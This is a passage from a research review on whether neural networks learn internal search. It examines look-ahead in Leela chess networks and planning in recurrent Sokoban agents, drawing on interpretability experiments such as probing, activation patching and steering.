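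The theorems imply nothing strict about the standard boards. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a table of the winners exists, and in principle a circuit of fixed depth with 10⁴⁷ entries could store it. *Playing Games with Algorithms* makes the same point about checkers, which a program could in theory play perfectly in constant time. The theorems do not establish how many layers or parameters an eight-by-eight board requires. They also concern exact answers for arbitrary positions, including some that may never arise in a game. Bläser and Czerner quote the mathematicians who proved the chess result as doubting that players could reach the positions in their proof.

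### Learning to search a graph

A more informative problem is to determine whether a path connects two points of a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Under standard conjectures, a fixed-depth transformer cannot do this for graphs of every size. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of vertices. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for any graph with up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. The theoretical limit on a fixed-depth transformer can therefore have little practical effect.

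Training does not always find such a solution. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers to take a graph with one-way edges, a start and a goal, and output the next vertex on a path to the goal. The networks had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. Simple random graphs usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then generated graphs in which every distance up to 20 steps was equally common and shortcuts did not work. A network trained on these was nearly perfect. Another, trained on distances up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

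Saparov and colleagues then traced how information moved between vertices inside the trained networks. For each vertex, the network builds up a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so five layers are enough for 32 steps. This qualifies as internal search, because the network follows many continuations at once and picks a move that leads to the goal. It has little in common with MCTS, since it doesn't visit vertices one after another and the only value it needs is whether the goal is reachable.

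Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. The share that learned the task fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero for the largest. Larger networks were no more reliable on graphs of up to 31 vertices. Networks that wrote out a depth-first search one step at a time needed only three layers, but they still struggled with larger graphs. All these networks were very small by current standards. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that larger models did learn connectivity more easily in grid-shaped graphs, but still had trouble with graphs made of many separate chains.

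Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, identified one reason for such failures. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs whose connected vertices are at most 3^L steps apart, and that it cannot handle greater distances if its weights are nonnegative. Two layers are therefore enough for nine steps. But when they trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random 20-vertex graphs, it was almost perfect on similar graphs and almost always failed on two separate chains of ten vertices, where no path is longer than nine steps.

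The network had learned to guess that two vertices with many edges are connected. Some training graphs contained paths too long for two layers to follow, and guessing was the only way to reduce the error on them. After Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, the same kind of network passed the chain test, though leaving in a small share of them did no harm.

Chess training data may have a similar effect. The result of a game usually depends on moves too far ahead for 15 layers to calculate, so training rewards heuristics that predict the result. A network could then rely on heuristics even in positions where a short search would fit in its layers.

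Chess also lacks two features that make graph search easy. In these experiments by Saparov, Ye and their colleagues, the input contains the whole graph, whereas a chess network has to generate future positions itself. Paths in a graph are also easy to join, because a path from A to B and one from B to C make a path from A to C. In chess, the opponent chooses every second move, so White can rarely force one particular position, only one of several. Joining two stretches of play therefore means tracking many possible endpoints.

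### Networks that repeat their layers

A recurrent or looped network applies the same layers several times, so it can perform more sequential steps without more parameters. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the depth of the circuit needed to reproduce such a network grows with the number of loops. The limit for fixed-depth transformers therefore does not apply if the number of loops grows with problem size.

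*To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) compares looping with chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps. The number of loops has to grow with the depth of a calculation, meaning its longest chain of dependent steps, while the number of written steps grows with its total size. A search tree four moves deep, with three moves at every turn, contains 121 positions in total. Looping would be much quicker for this tree, provided the network had room for all the positions it needed at one time.

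Extra loops are useful only if the network has learned a step that is worth repeating. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a simplified looped transformer on paths of four vertices, using three loops, and tested it on paths of 16. With six loops it identified every connection correctly, but with too few it missed connections and with too many it reported false ones. Its state after t loops is

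H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

H(t) is a table with one entry for each pair of vertices. P spreads information one step along the edges, and every entry of E has the same value. Each loop triples the number of steps, so H(t) links more distant vertices. But if γ is less than 1, each loop also brings all the entries closer to the same value, until separate paths look connected. With γ = 0.99, for example, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.88 after three loops, 0.03 after six and 0.00002 after seven.

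Yang and colleagues show that γ ends up below 1 when training uses too few loops to resolve the training graphs completely. Training on problems that exceed the network's depth produces a bias, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, and here each additional loop makes the bias worse.

Large recurrent models do not necessarily use their loops to search either. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that recurrent language models often settle into a state that further loops barely change, or go through the same stages as an ordinary network. A recurrent agent that plays Sokoban has given researchers a better chance to see what a network does with extra steps. The Leela network, however, has only 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to fit within them.

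## What has been found inside chess networks

Researchers have looked for future moves inside two of Leela's networks. Three studies examined the 15-layer network described above (T82-768x15x24h), and a fourth examined a larger successor, BT4. The main experiments ran the network once per position, without tree search.

T82 is a transformer, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) say in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, although Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional. Jenner and colleagues, who worked directly with its weights, note that some other Leela networks are convolutional but this one is not. The "24h" in its name stands for 24 attention heads per layer, which an AlphaZero-style convolutional network does not have. The difference in design probably explains part of the rating gap between Leela's network in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament and the convolutional one that Monroe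 and colleagues tested.

An attention head passes information between squares. For each of the 64 squares, it calculates how much information to take from every square, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. T82 keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so researchers can look for signs of a future move in the activations of the squares it involves.

### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

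A network may handle most positions with patterns, so Jenner and colleagues chose positions where simple patterns were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, and kept those that T82 solved but a Leela network with only 390,000 parameters did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, since otherwise there would be no single future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained after this filtering, so the results cannot show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

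The selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, which opens a file, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook move is the third in the line, counting both players' moves. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move to h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

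### Disrupting the third move

Activation patching requires a second position that differs from the first in one detail. Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. They looked for a change that sharply lowered T82's rating of the winning move but barely affected the tiny network's output. In the example, the change was on h6. They then ran T82 on the original position, replaced one square's activations after one layer with those from the altered position, and ran the remaining layers as usual.

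They measured the damage in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In the early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, g6 mattered most, because the network computes a move's probability from the final activations of its starting and landing squares. In between, h4 became important, although no piece had moved there yet.

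The same thing happened across the whole set of puzzles. After layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the two landing squares. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

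Attention head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example is from h4 to g6. Setting only the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. It lowered the log odds far more than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights.

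Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information away from the square where it lands. In the example, this would prevent the rook heads from using what a rook on h4 attacks. In 60% of puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The choice of the first move therefore depends partly on what the piece could do after the third move.

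### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move from the network's activations and the landing square of the first move. On puzzles not used to train it, the probe was right 92% of the time using activations from after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe could not have computed most of the answers by itself.

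The probe and the interventions together meet the definition of look-ahead, because the future move can be decoded and disrupting it changes the present choice. The evidence is weaker for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the winning line in each puzzle.

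### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to T82 with longer puzzles and found signs inside the network of moves up to the seventh in the line. The count starts with the move the network is about to choose, so the seventh move is six turns away. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. T82's useful look-ahead is therefore probably closer to five moves than seven.

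The effect also depends on where the moves land. Cruz compared sequences of a move, the opponent's reply and the next move by the first player:

| Sequence | Effect of patching the next move's landing square |
|---|---|
| The reply lands where the first player has just moved, and the next move goes elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The next move lands on the same square as the reply | Weak |

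The order was the same whether the sequence covered moves one to three or moves three to five, and L12H12 responded to roughly the same types of sequence at both distances. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths, which would be surprising if it had only memorized separate combinations. But the rule has exceptions and holds only partly for the seventh move. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in other lines. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

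The opponent's moves are harder to find. Cruz's probes could read them from the activations, but patching their landing squares had little direct effect when no other move in the line landed there. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter much. They add that weakening the opponent's best reply does not make the first move worse, so an experiment that looks for damage to the first move could miss the reply's role. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the value of a continuation depends on the opponent's best reply.

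### Two lines at once

To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The network also had to assign high probability to the next two moves in each line, and the landing squares had to be distinct enough to tell the lines apart. Only 609 puzzles met these criteria.

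Suppose the two lines are A and B. Patching the landing square of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and the same held with A and B swapped. The network therefore represents parts of two continuations at once, and each affects the choice. The effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments and varied between types of puzzle. The published plots cover only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

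The network could produce this result by scoring A and B separately, without comparing them before its output. If each first move has a probability of 45% and a disruption halves the weight of B, rescaling the probabilities to add up to one raises A to 58%. Separate scoring still counts as internal search if each score depends on what would follow the move. Cruz's experiment comes close to showing that it does, but does not show that the network estimates how good the position at the end of each line would be.

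In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of separate scoring in BT4. A single number inside a network usually mixes several kinds of information, so they trained substitutes for the network's components that express the same computation in terms of features. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on a given square. One feature is active exactly where the opponent has a knight, and another marks the squares that a bishop can reach.

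For a given move, the researchers removed features from the network one at a time and measured how much the move's probability changed. They call the most influential features and the links between them the move's reasoning pathway. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one set.

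| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.1% | 13 |
| Network strongly prefers one move | 1.6% | 3 |
| Network nearly undecided | 8.4% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.2% | Fewer than 1 |

Features also mostly affect later features in their own pathway. When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by 2%.

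BT4 therefore evaluates its candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design makes this more likely, because the network computes each move's probability from the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A network that scored every move from patterns in the current position alone could also have separate pathways, so the overlap figures are evidence of parallel scoring but not of internal search.

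Some individual pathways include later moves. In a position with the same knight sacrifice on g6, Lin and colleagues found features for the rook's attack from h4 that influenced the choice of the knight move. In another position, the pathway for a queen check included features for the opponent's threat of mate in one, which the check also prevented. That is some evidence that BT4 takes the opponent's moves into account. But these are selected cases, and the substitutes only approximate the network's components.

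### The preferred move after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked which move T82 would play if it stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a certain point and passed the result through the usual policy output, a method called the logit lens. They then had these shortened networks play each other. The full network finished 24 points below the Leela policy from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, which they used to set the scale, but the difference is within the margin of error.

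| Layers used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (encoded position only) | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,117 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| 15 (full network) | 2,268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 points, slightly more than half of the full network's rating on this scale. Before these layers, the network's ranking of the legal moves has almost no relation to its final ranking. The ratings may understate what the middle layers have computed, because the policy output was trained to use only the last layer. The probes, for example, could already detect future moves in layers well before the last.

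One puzzle shows how much the ranking of moves can change from layer to layer. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving checkmate with a rook move to h6. The first layers favour captures. By layer 9, a queen check that loses the queen leads with 49%. At layer 12, the rook move leads with 52%, although it works only after the sacrifice. The knight sacrifice takes the lead at layer 13 with 49% and finishes with 88%.

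Sandmann and colleagues interpret this as a progression through increasingly complex heuristics. The rook move that temporarily led is also the third move in the winning line. The network may have represented this mating move before it settled on the right order, or it may have ranked the move highly because it put the rook on that file. The logit lens shows only which move the network would play if its output were read at a given layer, so it cannot distinguish a plan being revised from a series of changing move rankings.

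### Forgotten puzzles

In the layer-by-layer readings, Sandmann and colleagues also found puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one, which they call forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network finds the winning side's later moves if it is given the first one.

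The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

An intermediate layer could pick the correct move by luck, because the early layers are biased toward captures and 78% of the solutions are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again showed that the third move's landing square was important, and the probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

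They also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead. In 3,781 of the puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square in L12H12 and one other head displaced it from first place in 32% of these puzzles. Cutting a different strong connection in each head instead did so in 8%. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for a substantial minority of the intermediate solutions. The true share may be higher, since the same information can take other routes through the network.

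The evaluator shares all 15 layers with the policy, yet in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. Before the move is played, it does no better than the policy. It puts the chance of winning at 22% on average in the puzzle position, and at 76% after the correct move. These puzzles illustrate why Leela's evaluator plays better than its policy when it is used to score every legal move.

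A small tree search benefits in the same way. Sandmann and colleagues ran the Leela engine on the forgotten puzzles, once with its usual policy and once with the policy read just before the last layer.

| Positions searched | Correct first move, usual policy | Correct first move, policy before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
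| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero by definition, because a search of one position plays the policy's top move. The policy still gives the correct move a median probability of 16%, high enough for the search to try it early.

The mistake does not come from the training targets either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces these targets, it gave the correct move 93% of the visits on average. Although the last layer goes wrong on these puzzles, without it the network would lose about 600 rating points and miss 23% of the puzzles it now solves.

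### Why the solution disappears

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers are too cautious. To test this, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluator, such as king safety and the threats each side is making. The late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

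They tested the explanation with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's activations to strengthen or weaken a tendency. They calculated the pattern from 10,000 ordinary game positions. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats just before the last layer. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the setting. Random patterns helped much less.

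This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions the network had already found. With the same setting, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that it used to solve. Bold moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so a more aggressive network will score better on puzzles whether or not it had already found the answers. The network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions likewise got better at puzzles and worse at games.

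Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4. In one position, White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%. It prefers a pawn capture that gives check, at 35.8%, and gives 26.1% to a different queen capture.

The pathway for the mating move contains features for the bishop's control of h7 and for the squares that Black's rook defends. When Lin and colleagues made the network represent h7 as defended by the rook, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. BT4 therefore appears to evaluate this mate partly by comparing attackers and defenders in the current position, which it can do without generating Black's replies.

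Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that registers this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the pawn protecting White's queen on h3 and making White's defence look stable, which leads the network to prefer a cautious move. This is a single position, and BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one, so the failure is not typical.

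### How close this comes to internal search

The evidence for look-ahead is strong. Jenner and colleagues established it for selected tactical positions, Cruz extended the finding to later moves, and Sandmann and colleagues found look-ahead even where the network then plays the wrong move. The best evidence for internal search is Cruz's experiment with two lines, which supports a narrow form of search. The network follows two short continuations, and each continuation raises or lowers the score of its own first move.

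None of the four studies found a separate estimate of the result for each line, or showed that an opponent's strong reply lowers the estimate for the line it refutes. The forgotten puzzles suggest that such estimates, if they exist, do not reliably determine which move the network chooses. T82 can represent the winning line and still choose a quiet move for other reasons, whereas MCTS would shift its visits to the winning move after evaluating that line.

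None of the studies found anything like a large search tree. The results fit the prediction in *Clarifying mesa optimization* that networks would mix heuristics with fragments of search. They also show that such a network can do more than react to patterns in the current position.

### Networks that learned from a search

These findings are less informative about the 2019 argument than they may seem, because Leela's networks learned to imitate a search. According to Jenner and colleagues, T82 was trained on games that an earlier network had played using MCTS. Its policy learned to reproduce the share of visits the search gave each move, a target that rewards look-ahead. BT4 belongs to the same line of networks and had the same kind of training.

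The DQN in Hubinger and colleagues' example receives no output from a search. Look-ahead might develop in that network too, but T82 and BT4 cannot show whether reinforcement learning alone would produce it.

These networks are weaker on their own than the programs that use them, as Leela's tournament ratings with and without search showed. A network can therefore look several moves ahead and still play much better with a tree search around it.

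## What has been found inside agents that solve puzzles

A small agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is the closest test so far of whether reinforcement learning alone produces search. It learned from rewards, without consulting a simulator or copying a search algorithm, and researchers have since worked out much of how it chooses its moves.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. A box can also block the only corridor to another box. An agent that always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often make a level unsolvable many moves before the mistake becomes obvious.

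Sokoban is PSPACE-complete on boards of unlimited size, like generalized chess with a draw rule. The levels in these studies have eight by eight squares inside an outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The agents train on 900,000 levels with a median solution length of 30 moves, and researchers test the agents on new levels. In the most common version, an agent earns 10 points for solving the level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

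### The DRC agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, called DRC for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". Its memory has the same layout as the puzzle. Each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs the three layers three times, for nine layer updates in sequence.

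Leela's network starts from scratch in every position, but DRC keeps its memory from one move to the next, so it can spread a long calculation over many moves. By its 30th move, it has run 270 layers in sequence. DRC's training is model-free. It makes an action more likely if the result is better than the network estimated, and less likely if it is worse.

Guez and colleagues compared DRC with ordinary networks and with agents whose designers had built in some form of planning.

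| Agent | Design | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Recurrent, with a grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates one line of play for each action | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM | Recurrent, without the grid layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree search built into the network | 1% | 57% |
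| VIN | Standard planning algorithm built into the network | 12% | 56% |

I2A had reached 90% in its developers' own tests, which were somewhat different. In Sokoban, ATreeC, which has a tree built into its network, did far worse than a network that had to learn its own method. ATreeC is closely related to TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues offered as a model of what a learned search might look like.

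DRC also gained from extra time. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the LSTM network did not improve. DRC's performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, compared with a published loss of 34% for I2A.

An explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A version of DRC with nine different layers solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a much smaller DRC network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

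Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by an agent's behaviour, namely generalizing to new situations, learning from little data and making use of extra time. A network could also behave this way by computing good heuristics over several passes, so these results do not show what the network does internally.

### Plans in the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plans directly. They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction the agent will come from if it steps onto the square, and the direction it will push a box if it pushes one off. The predictions for the whole board form a map of arrows.

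Each probe had only 160 parameters, and its input was the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square being probed. It was far more accurate than a probe given the puzzle itself, so the network had already done most of the computation. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved accuracy.

Reading the map after every pass through the layers shows how a plan develops. Chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. Some plans then change. In one level, the agent first plans to push a box down a short corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few passes, the agent switches to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target. One of them can reach no other target, and the agent soon plans to push the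 other box to a different one.

To test whether the agent uses these maps, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it normally avoids.

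| Layer changed | Agent rerouted | Agent rerouted, random patterns | Box rerouted | Box rerouted, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied widely in their effects, but on average they did much worse than the probes' patterns in every layer. The maps therefore meet the same definition of look-ahead as Jenner and colleagues' findings in chess, and they cover much longer stretches of play.

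The plans also help explain why extra time benefits the agent. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, its maps predicted what it would do with steadily greater accuracy. Bush and colleagues then compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions with more readable plans also solved more additional levels when they had time to think. This is only a correlation, since both could improve with training for separate reasons, but it is what we would expect if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan.

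### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, trained their own DRC agent with 1.29 million parameters. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they report that a probe could predict at least 90% of the agent's box moves 50 steps in advance.

Interventions on difficult standard levels changed one step of the plan at a time. Editing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49% of the time on average. The rate was 82.5% when only one of the alternative directions had to work, excluding those that would obviously trap the box. Editing the agent's own planned path worked only 7% and 21% of the time by the same two measures. The plan for the boxes therefore matters most, and the agent's walking mostly follows from it.

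The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. Their explanation is that the agent is gaining time to compute, and several experiments support it:

- Plans were worse than usual when a cycle began and improved about 60% faster during it than at comparable times in other levels.
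- Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- Agents retrained with a cheaper "do nothing" action used it in place of many of the steps they would have spent walking in circles.

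The extra thinking time is valuable because early mistakes are permanent. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have them. The agent learned to take extra time to compute when its plan was unfinished, even though it was trained only on the results of its moves and never rewarded for thinking longer.

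Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the agent performs internal search. A probe failed to detect the value of each plan, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent refines a plan with heuristics and does not compare several by value. Both results are weak evidence, because a simple probe can miss a value that the network stores in an unexpected form, and the levels that are hard for A\* would differ from those that are hard for another kind of search.

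### How the network builds a route

A year later, much the same group traced the calculation through the network's weights and found that they could read the plan without a probe (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network's three layers have 96 channels in all, each holding one number per square. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means a box there will be pushed right. They identified 59 channels that store parts of paths. Preventing these from carrying information between steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

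Suppose a target is several squares to the right of a box. The first layers of the network activate the "right" channel near the box and near the target. The weights between one pass and the next then copy the activation to adjacent squares. One set of weights extends the path forward from the box, since a box pushed right arrives on the next square to the right, and another set extends it backward from the target. Each layer can extend the path by one square. The connections between channels that let a path turn a corner are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something stops it.

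Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, a form of backtracking that erases the last few steps and leaves room for another route. In one large level, a path ran into a wall, retreated to an earlier junction and took the other branch. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall instead.

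If two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split. The stronger activation grows and the weaker one disappears. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the two channels left both routes active.

The researchers also used this account to fix a failure in levels much larger than those in training, where activations fade before the two ends of a path can meet. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, while the original failed above 15 by 15. The same kinds of channels and connections appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including how the network decides which box to push first and why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the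 whole plan.

### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues say that the agent's method strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends. In 2024 the FAR.AI researchers leaned toward the view that the agent does not search, but in 2025 they presented it as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizing agent. By then they had evidence of competing routes and of a mechanism that chooses between them. Researchers still dispute whether the network evaluates the routes or just keeps whichever is stronger.

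Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations work like values. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, both effects travel along the path, and the network chooses the route with the higher activation. But their experiment shows that these values do not estimate the result. They placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The agent usually takes short routes only because they usually connect first.

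Ignoring a route's length is a small error, since six extra pushes reduce the score by about 0.6 points and solving the level earns 10. Failing to distinguish routes that solve the level from routes that make it unsolvable would matter more. Bush and colleagues' corridor example suggests that the network can distinguish them, but the known mechanism explains only how a path retreats from an obstacle. Nobody has traced how the network detects that pushing a box along an open corridor would cut off another box.

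An experiment could settle whether the network chooses routes by their predicted consequences. Researchers would place two finished, equally strong routes in its memory, one of which would trap a second box. If the network dropped that route, but kept it once the researchers removed the second box from its representation of the level, it would be choosing by predicted consequences. If it chose by strength alone, it would be evaluating only whether a route connects.

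Even in the second outcome, the agent would be searching for routes in the same limited sense as Saparov and colleagues' graph networks, which evaluated a path only by whether it reached the goal. It generates alternatives, rejects those that fail and settles on one that works. It is unknown whether it also compares complete plans for all four boxes.

DRC extends a path by applying the same procedure repeatedly. *Clarifying mesa optimization* predicted that trained networks would not do this, but that prediction was about networks that cannot repeat a layer, whereas DRC repeats its layers.

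### Agents with a place to search

Other Sokoban agents certainly examine alternatives, because search is built into their design. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018), which shares its lead author with the DRC paper, keeps the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replaces its formulas with small networks. One network chooses which branch to explore. Another updates the record for each position after a simulation, storing a list of learned numbers instead of a visit count and a mean. The program uses the true rules to generate positions and learns from examples of correct moves, so it does not test reinforcement learning.

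With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS with the same number of simulations solved about 30% with a learned evaluator, and about 65% when it also had a learned policy. As a control, the researchers gave an otherwise identical network a sham simulator that always returned the current position. This network did worse, so MCTSnet was using the simulated future positions and not just the extra computation.

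In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) left more of the search to learning. Before each real move, their agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model of the game. At each step it picks an action and decides whether to continue or return to the current position. It receives a summary of the results so far, but no rule for using it, and earns rewards only for real moves.

The agent learned its own search method, in which it tends to go back to the start after an irreversible mistake, whereas MCTS goes back whenever it reaches a new position. Training with nine imaginary steps per move worked as well as training with 19. An agent with neither the summary nor its own memory never learned to plan, because it could not keep track of what it had tried.

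| Agent | Source of future positions | Training | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTSnet | True rules | Examples of correct moves | 84% |
| Thinker | Learned model | 50 million steps of reinforcement learning | 95% |
| DRC | None outside the network | 50 million steps of reinforcement learning | 93% |
| DRC | None outside the network | 1 billion steps of reinforcement learning | 99% |

After equal experience, a separate model gave Thinker only a small advantage over DRC, and Thinker needs 20 steps of computation for each real move. DRC may do better on Sokoban than it would on other problems, because its grid-shaped memory suits the puzzle unusually well.

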